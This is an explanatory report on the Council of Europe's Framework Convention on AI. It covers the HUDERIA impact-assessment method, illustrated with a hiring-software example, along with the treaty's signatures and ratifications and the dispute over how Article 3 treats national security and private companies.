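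One example in the Council of Europe guidance is a regional employment agency that uses machine learning to filter about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public-sector jobs. Suppose the agency trains the software on its recruiters' past decisions, and the software passes 4,000 applications to a recruiter and rejects the other 6,000 without anyone reading them.

The agency's team would start with a context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. It describes what the software is for, what data it uses and whom it could affect. It then looks for risk factors in the field where the agency will use the software, in the way developers built it and in the way staff will work with it. Past recruiters may have been biased, for example, and busy ones may trust the software too much. The team works out which rights are at stake, here mainly equal treatment, work and privacy, and makes a first estimate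 of four variables:

- scale: how serious the harm would be
- scope: how many people it would affect, and for how long
- reversibility: how far the agency could undo it
- probability: how likely it is

COBRA ends with triage. If the risk is negligible, the team can skip the remaining elements. It can also conclude that nobody should use the software. A set of "zero questions" helps with this decision, including whether existing methods would do the job better and whether the data are good enough. The agency might find that it doesn't need AI, because if applicants filled in a one-page form, a recruiter spending three minutes on each could read 10,000 in 500 hours, roughly a third of a working year.

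If the agency still wants it, the team may then consult people the software could affect, especially those most at risk and those with little influence over the project. Team members also consider what their own backgrounds might lead them to miss. If they have all had unbroken careers, they may not think about gaps in a CV until a carers' group mentions them.

In the risk and impact assessment, the team studies how the harm could come about and estimates the four variables more carefully. Suppose a year's trial has 2,000 applicants with a career gap and 8,000 without one. The software passes 400 of those with a gap (20%) and 3,600 of those without (45%). This doesn't prove bias, because the applicants may differ in experience. So recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications. They would have passed 25% of the rejected applicants with a gap, but only 5% of the others. The software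 rejected 1,600 people with a gap, so it wrongly rejects about 400 of them a year.

That figure is part of the scope. The scale is greater for people who have been out of work for a long time. The agency can reverse a rejection while the job is open, but can hardly do so afterwards. The probability is high because the trial has already produced the harm. The team should also find out whether neighbouring agencies use the same product, because it might then reject the same people everywhere.

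The last element is a mitigation plan. HUDERIA ranks the options: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position or, as a last resort, compensate them. The agency could avoid this harm by not letting the software reject anyone, or reduce it by having a recruiter read all 1,600 rejected applications with a gap. It could also reconsider applicants for jobs that are still open and perhaps compensate those who missed out. The plan sets out who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, how applicants can complain. The team reviews the assessment when the software, the law or the job market changes.

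A careful agency following these steps would probably find the 400 people. It would have to decide for itself whether 400 is too many, because HUDERIA sets no fixed thresholds and lets each team choose how to combine the variables. Consultation is optional, and the organisation that wants the software can do the whole assessment itself. This flexibility makes the method manageable for a small public body, but a careless one could use it to justify a decision it had already made.

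### The HUDERIA session of 16 December

The Council held a networking session on the method the next day. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute moderated it online, and the Internet Governance Forum published the captions as *Risk & impact assessment of AI on human rights & democracy* (2024). They contain prepared talks but no audience questions.

Hirano came closest to criticism when he called the steps for involving stakeholders "demanding" if an organisation wanted to follow them precisely, though he thought they could serve as a benchmark. Japan's own guidelines list what developers, deployers and users should each do. He expected HUDERIA to be useful when governments buy AI systems, and asked for concrete examples because few people know this kind of assessment. The method was less than three weeks old, and none of the speakers described a completed assessment.

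O'Shaughnessy compared HUDERIA with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Organisations can use the NIST framework for any kind of AI risk. He said HUDERIA has more detail on involving the people affected and giving them a remedy. A White House memorandum of March 2024, then in force, also required federal agencies to test and monitor AI that affects rights, such as software that helps decide who gets benefits.

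Two speakers came from the standards bodies that Schneider had mentioned to Deliz-Aguirre. Wael William Diab chaired the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, which had published about 30 standards and was working on about 50 more. Its members turn words such as "explainable" into technical requirements that are much closer to a programmer's daily work than anything in the treaty.

Clara Neppel of IEEE, an engineers' association, explained why this takes time. Privacy specialists use "transparency" to mean openness about what data an organisation collects, while AI specialists use it to mean that people can understand a system's decisions. A lawyer and a programmer on the same HUDERIA team could agree that a system must be transparent and then check for different things. IEEE's standard on ethical design took five years to write.

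Myoung Shin Kim described how LG AI Research, a Korean corporate laboratory, assesses the ethical impact of every project. Staff assign each problem to a person with a deadline and attach the results to the project's final report. Kim did not mention any project that the process had stopped.

Heramb Podar of the Center for AI and Digital Policy was the only civil society speaker on either panel. His organisation had urged the US Senate to ratify the treaty. He warned that governments had accepted UNESCO's principles on AI but were slow to apply them, and a treaty that leaves so much to national measures carries the same risk.

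### What the Council added in 2025 and 2026

Schneider told the Riyadh audience that the committee would work in 2025 on a much more detailed document, with questionnaires. The Committee of Ministers approved the HUDERIA methodology on 26 February 2025 (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA*). In June the Council of Europe launched an academy and a platform to help people apply it (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*). The treaty committee adopted detailed material in November, but only for COBRA. Ministers approved that material on 25 February 2026 (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Model*, 2026).

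The new material contains questions about risk factors, with examples, and a list of 17 areas of concern. The entry on democracy lists disinformation and manipulation among the risks, which makes it more specific than the panel's reply to Viltrakienė. A social media company could use the entry to examine its recommendation system, but HUDERIA does not require it to do so.

In the preface to the COBRA material, the Council states that HUDERIA is "not a means for implementing" the Convention, but the committee now in charge calls the HUDERIA Model its "principal operational instrument" for putting the Convention into practice (Council of Europe, 2026). The disclaimer may be meant to reassure governments that prefer their own methods.

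That committee, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, began work on 1 January 2026, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*. Schneider became its vice-chair in April, as the Council of Europe reports in *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026). Participants at a February meeting had discussed an online tool and a study of what private companies need, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*.

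The Council of Europe gave the committee until 31 December 2026 to produce guidance on stakeholder engagement and on who is responsible for what in an AI project. Hirano had called the stakeholder steps demanding in December 2024. The supporting material for those steps was not yet available when the Council published the collected HUDERIA texts in April 2026.

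## After Riyadh: who has signed and ratified, and what covers private companies

When the Riyadh panel met in December 2024, ten states and the EU had signed the Convention. By late October 2026, ten more states had signed, most recently Albania on 15 June 2026, but only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an official register. The treaty was therefore not in force. The Council of Europe (2026) also counted 21 signatories when Albania signed.

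Fifteen of the 20 states that have signed are members of the Council of Europe. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed in its own name, presumably because they are leaving the treaty to the EU. Of the 19 Council members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing it, during a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). It first needed the consent of the European Parliament, which voted in favour on 11 March by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

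Ratifying probably asked little of the EU. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the Convention as a global baseline and the AI Act and related EU laws as a higher standard. (The headline is slightly wrong, because the EU had signed in 2024 and Parliament was voting on ratification.)

A more serious error is the claim that the treaty took effect in November 2025. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI, said that enough countries had ratified, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. The Dutch register lists no ratification by the United Kingdom or Norway and no signature by France. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the legal scholar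 Stoyanova counted Uruguay's September 2025 signature but found that no state had ratified. The false date is believable because, under the treaty's formula, a fifth ratification in July 2025 would have brought the treaty into force that November.

### Four ratifications short

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. After the EU's ratification, four more are needed, and because the EU is not a member state, at least three of those four must come from member states.

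Which states ratify therefore matters more than how large they are. If the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel ratified, the total would reach five, but the treaty would still not be in force because too few of the five would be Council of Europe members. Ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough.

With the three-month wait, a last ratification in December 2026 would bring the Convention into force on 1 April 2027, and one in January 2027 would bring it into force on 1 May. If the last ratification came on 31 January instead of 1 February, the Convention would enter into force a month sooner.

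If the treaty enters into force on 1 April 2027, the Conference of the Parties would have until April 2028 to agree its rules of procedure. The first parties would have to report by April 2029, almost five years after the Council adopted the text. The Council can invite the Caribbean states that Nigel Cassimire asked about in Riyadh to join only after the treaty enters into force.

### The countries from the two sessions

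The governments that appeared at the IGF sessions, or that Bjørn Berge welcomed into the talks in Kyoto, have a mixed record.

| Country | Connection with the sessions | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, United States | Spoke in Riyadh | 5 September 2024 |
| Canada, Japan | Spoke in Riyadh | 11 February 2025 |
| Uruguay | New to the talks at the time of Kyoto | 2 September 2025 |
| Costa Rica, Peru | New to the talks at the time of Kyoto | None |
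| Argentina | New to the talks at the time of Kyoto; its speaker could not connect in Riyadh | None |
| Australia, Türkiye | Spoke in Riyadh | None |

Canada and Japan signed 58 days after the Riyadh session. Tetsushi Hirano had told the audience that Japan was speeding up its preparations, and its signature supports his statement. The session is very unlikely to have caused Japan to sign, since governments usually prepare for months beforehand. Switzerland, Thomas Schneider's country, signed later, on 27 March 2025.

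Of the four Latin American states that had just joined the talks in October 2023, only Uruguay has signed. Mexico, which also helped negotiate the text, has not signed. Taking part did not commit these countries to anything, and those that have not signed can still do so without an invitation.

The missing signatures of two countries represented on the Riyadh panel are more awkward. Brendan Dowling had urged governments to set expectations for AI early, yet Australia had not signed 22 months later. Işıl Selen Denemeç had called a binding international instrument essential, yet Türkiye is now one of only four Council of Europe members outside the EU that have not signed. Both countries can regulate AI without this treaty.

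Allison Peters's remark that American priorities on AI were bipartisan has not been properly tested. The United States signed under President Biden and was still on the list of signatories in October 2026, well into President Trump's second term, but leaving a predecessor's signature in place requires almost nothing of an administration. The lack of a US ratification isn't strong evidence either, because Britain, Canada and Japan have not ratified. A vote in the US Senate would be better evidence, because consent to a treaty requires two-thirds of the senators present, which in practice usually means votes from both parties. It is unclear whether the Trump administration intends to ask for one.

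### What Article 3 covers

*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) calls the treaty's scope, meaning whom it should cover, the "most challenging and disputed provision" of the negotiations. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, followed the talks for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians that gives opinions on draft treaties.

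The result is Article 3 of the Convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature. Suppose a company sells facial recognition software widely, and a city police force uses it to look for burglars. The police are a public authority, so the whole Convention applies. It also applies if the police pay a security firm to run the cameras.

If an intelligence agency buys the same software to follow suspected spies, the state "shall not be required" to apply the AI treaty, because the activity relates to protecting its national security. The agency must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. In a Council of Europe member state, it would also still have to respect the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state could drop the AI treaty's own requirements, such as a documented risk assessment.

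According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the national security exemption depends on the purpose of the work, not on who does it. A contractor helping a security agency find spies would be exempt. If the agency lent its system to the city police for burglary cases, the Convention would cover that use. The exemption is harder to apply when a government describes ordinary policing as national security, because the government itself initially decides whether it applies.

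The Convention exempts national defence without conditions, so it does not apply when an army uses the software, though other international law still binds the army.

The research exemption covers systems that are not yet available for use. For example, a company can train its software on pictures of volunteers without the treaty applying. If it tests the software on passengers in a railway station, the exemption no longer holds, because the test could interfere with their privacy. The exemption is also temporary. The drafters wrote that once a system reaches users, it should in principle comply with the Convention, including in how it was designed and developed. A company that ignores discrimination during development therefore cannot rely on the exemption once the product is in use.

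The last customer is a supermarket chain that wants to recognise known shoplifters. It is a private company acting for itself, so each state can choose how to meet its duty to "address risks and impacts" from such uses in line with the treaty's purpose. The state can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the principles, the remedies and the rules on risk, to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

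When it signs or ratifies, a state has to declare which option it has chosen, and it may change that choice at any time. It may not use the choice to escape its existing human rights obligations.

### Norway, Ukraine and the EU

Norway, Ukraine and the EU have made declarations so far. The other 18 signatories need not do so until they ratify, so nobody can yet be sure how Britain, Japan or the United States would treat companies under the treaty.

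On the day it signed, Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, and it listed no exceptions. If the supermarket were in Oslo, Norway's measures on transparency, discrimination, privacy, accountability and complaints would have to cover the shop's cameras.

Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed on 15 May 2025, but did not name any. Under the explanatory report, these can include "administrative and voluntary measures", so a code of conduct for shops might be enough. Ukraine may do far more, but its declaration doesn't commit it to do so. Ukraine also declared that the Convention will not apply in territory under Russian occupation until it regains control there.

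In the longest declaration, the EU says it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU "through the implementation of" the AI Act. Other EU law may contribute. The European Commission (2025) attached a draft of this declaration to its proposal for ratification.

The EU has formally made the same choice as Norway, but in practice it has declared that it will meet its obligations through an existing law, the AI Act. This gives companies some certainty, since they can read the Act instead of guessing what a treaty principle requires of them. If the EU weakened the Act, companies would have to do less, and the EU would have to show that what remained still satisfied the Convention. The EU's declaration may also be narrower than Norway's. It arguably excludes a company that develops a system in the EU purely for export,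 although the treaty is meant to cover a system's life from the design stage.

It is unclear how much the two options differ. Stoyanova finds them hard to tell apart because the explanatory report requires real measures under both and lets the state decide what kind. Even the duties in Chapters II to VI leave states much room, and the report allows industry agreements to count as measures. The main difference is probably how much each state has to cover. Norway has to account for every principle, including complaints and risk assessment, while Ukraine could address only the risks it considers serious and defend the gaps more easily.

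### The argument over the choice

The first drafts gave governments no such option. Stoyanova shows that the versions the Council published in June 2022 and February 2023 covered AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". They also gave people specific rights, including a right to human review. Both provisions were missing from the July 2023 draft, which came shortly after the press reported the American-led push to leave companies out. By the time Merve Hickok asked in Kyoto for companies to meet the same standards as public bodies, the negotiators had already removed the wording that would have required this.

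Negotiators changed the provision to the present choice only in the last rounds, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024). Ævarsdóttir writes that the closed drafting group settled the final compromises on scope "at the very last stages" and that the full committee then had no time to debate them properly. States had excluded observers from that group in 2022, so the observers were absent when it settled these compromises, and the assurance that they could comment between drafts was of little use by then.

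Critics argue that private companies develop and run many AI systems, so a treaty that is looser on companies misses much of the problem. The committee for which Ævarsdóttir wrote called the result "a significant loophole" in its draft opinion. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly later expressed regret that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally. The Forum on Information and Democracy objected that "appropriate measures" was vague and thought social media had already shown the danger of leaving an important technology to private interests.

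Ævarsdóttir also collected objections from bodies closer to the talks. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had representatives in the EU's negotiating delegation but warned publicly, in the week of the final session, that such general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty in different ways. It also complained that the draft contained no "red lines", meaning uses of AI that every party must prohibit. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer, wanted equal treatment of companies and objected to leaving out national security, where AI can greatly extend surveillance. It argued that human rights law already lets states restrict some rights for security, under supervision, so a separate exemption was unnecessary.

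As a compromise on security, the Assembly's committee proposed letting states restrict the Convention where this was "necessary" to protect national security or defence. Under the present text, an activity need only be "related to" security. A government that scanned every traveller's face at every station could easily claim a relation to security, but would struggle to show that scanning everyone was necessary. The committee proposed eleven amendments in all, including protection for whistleblowers and a reference to human review, but none of them is in the treaty.

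Negotiators defended the flexible text by saying that countries with different legal systems had to be able to join. The explanatory report refers to the "underlying diversity of legal systems, traditions and practices" among the parties, and Schneider had made much the same argument in Kyoto. Ævarsdóttir's committee accepted part of this argument and understood why the text was so general. It hoped that reports to the Conference of the Parties and pressure from other governments would raise standards over time. The drafters also expected countries that chose the looser option to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved.

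Campaigners answered this in a letter to Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state. They argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards they were ready to accept. This is a good argument about who should bear the consequences of an American objection. But an exception could have left the United States with no duty at all regarding companies, whereas "other appropriate measures" still leaves it with one. The present text is weak because the easier option is open to every country, including those that might have accepted the stricter one. Ukraine, a Council member, is the only state to have chosen the easier option so far, although the negotiators had distant legal systems in mind.

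The loophole is also smaller in Europe than critics sometimes suggest, because the European Court of Human Rights already requires states to protect people against abuses by private actors, and Article 3 leaves that duty unchanged. A state's choice of how to cover private companies matters more for people in Canada, Japan and the United States, which are outside the court's jurisdiction. Flexibility on this point was supposed to make it possible for those countries to join.

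All three governments that needed the concession have signed, which is some evidence for the negotiators' position, but none has ratified. Only the EU has ratified, and it chose the option the critics wanted for everyone.

Outsiders also cannot find out which governments would have refused a stricter text. Stoyanova asked the treaty committee's secretariat for the negotiating papers, and it told her in April 2025 that states' positions are not public. This is normal at the Council of Europe, which in the 1960s rejected a proposal to publish such papers.
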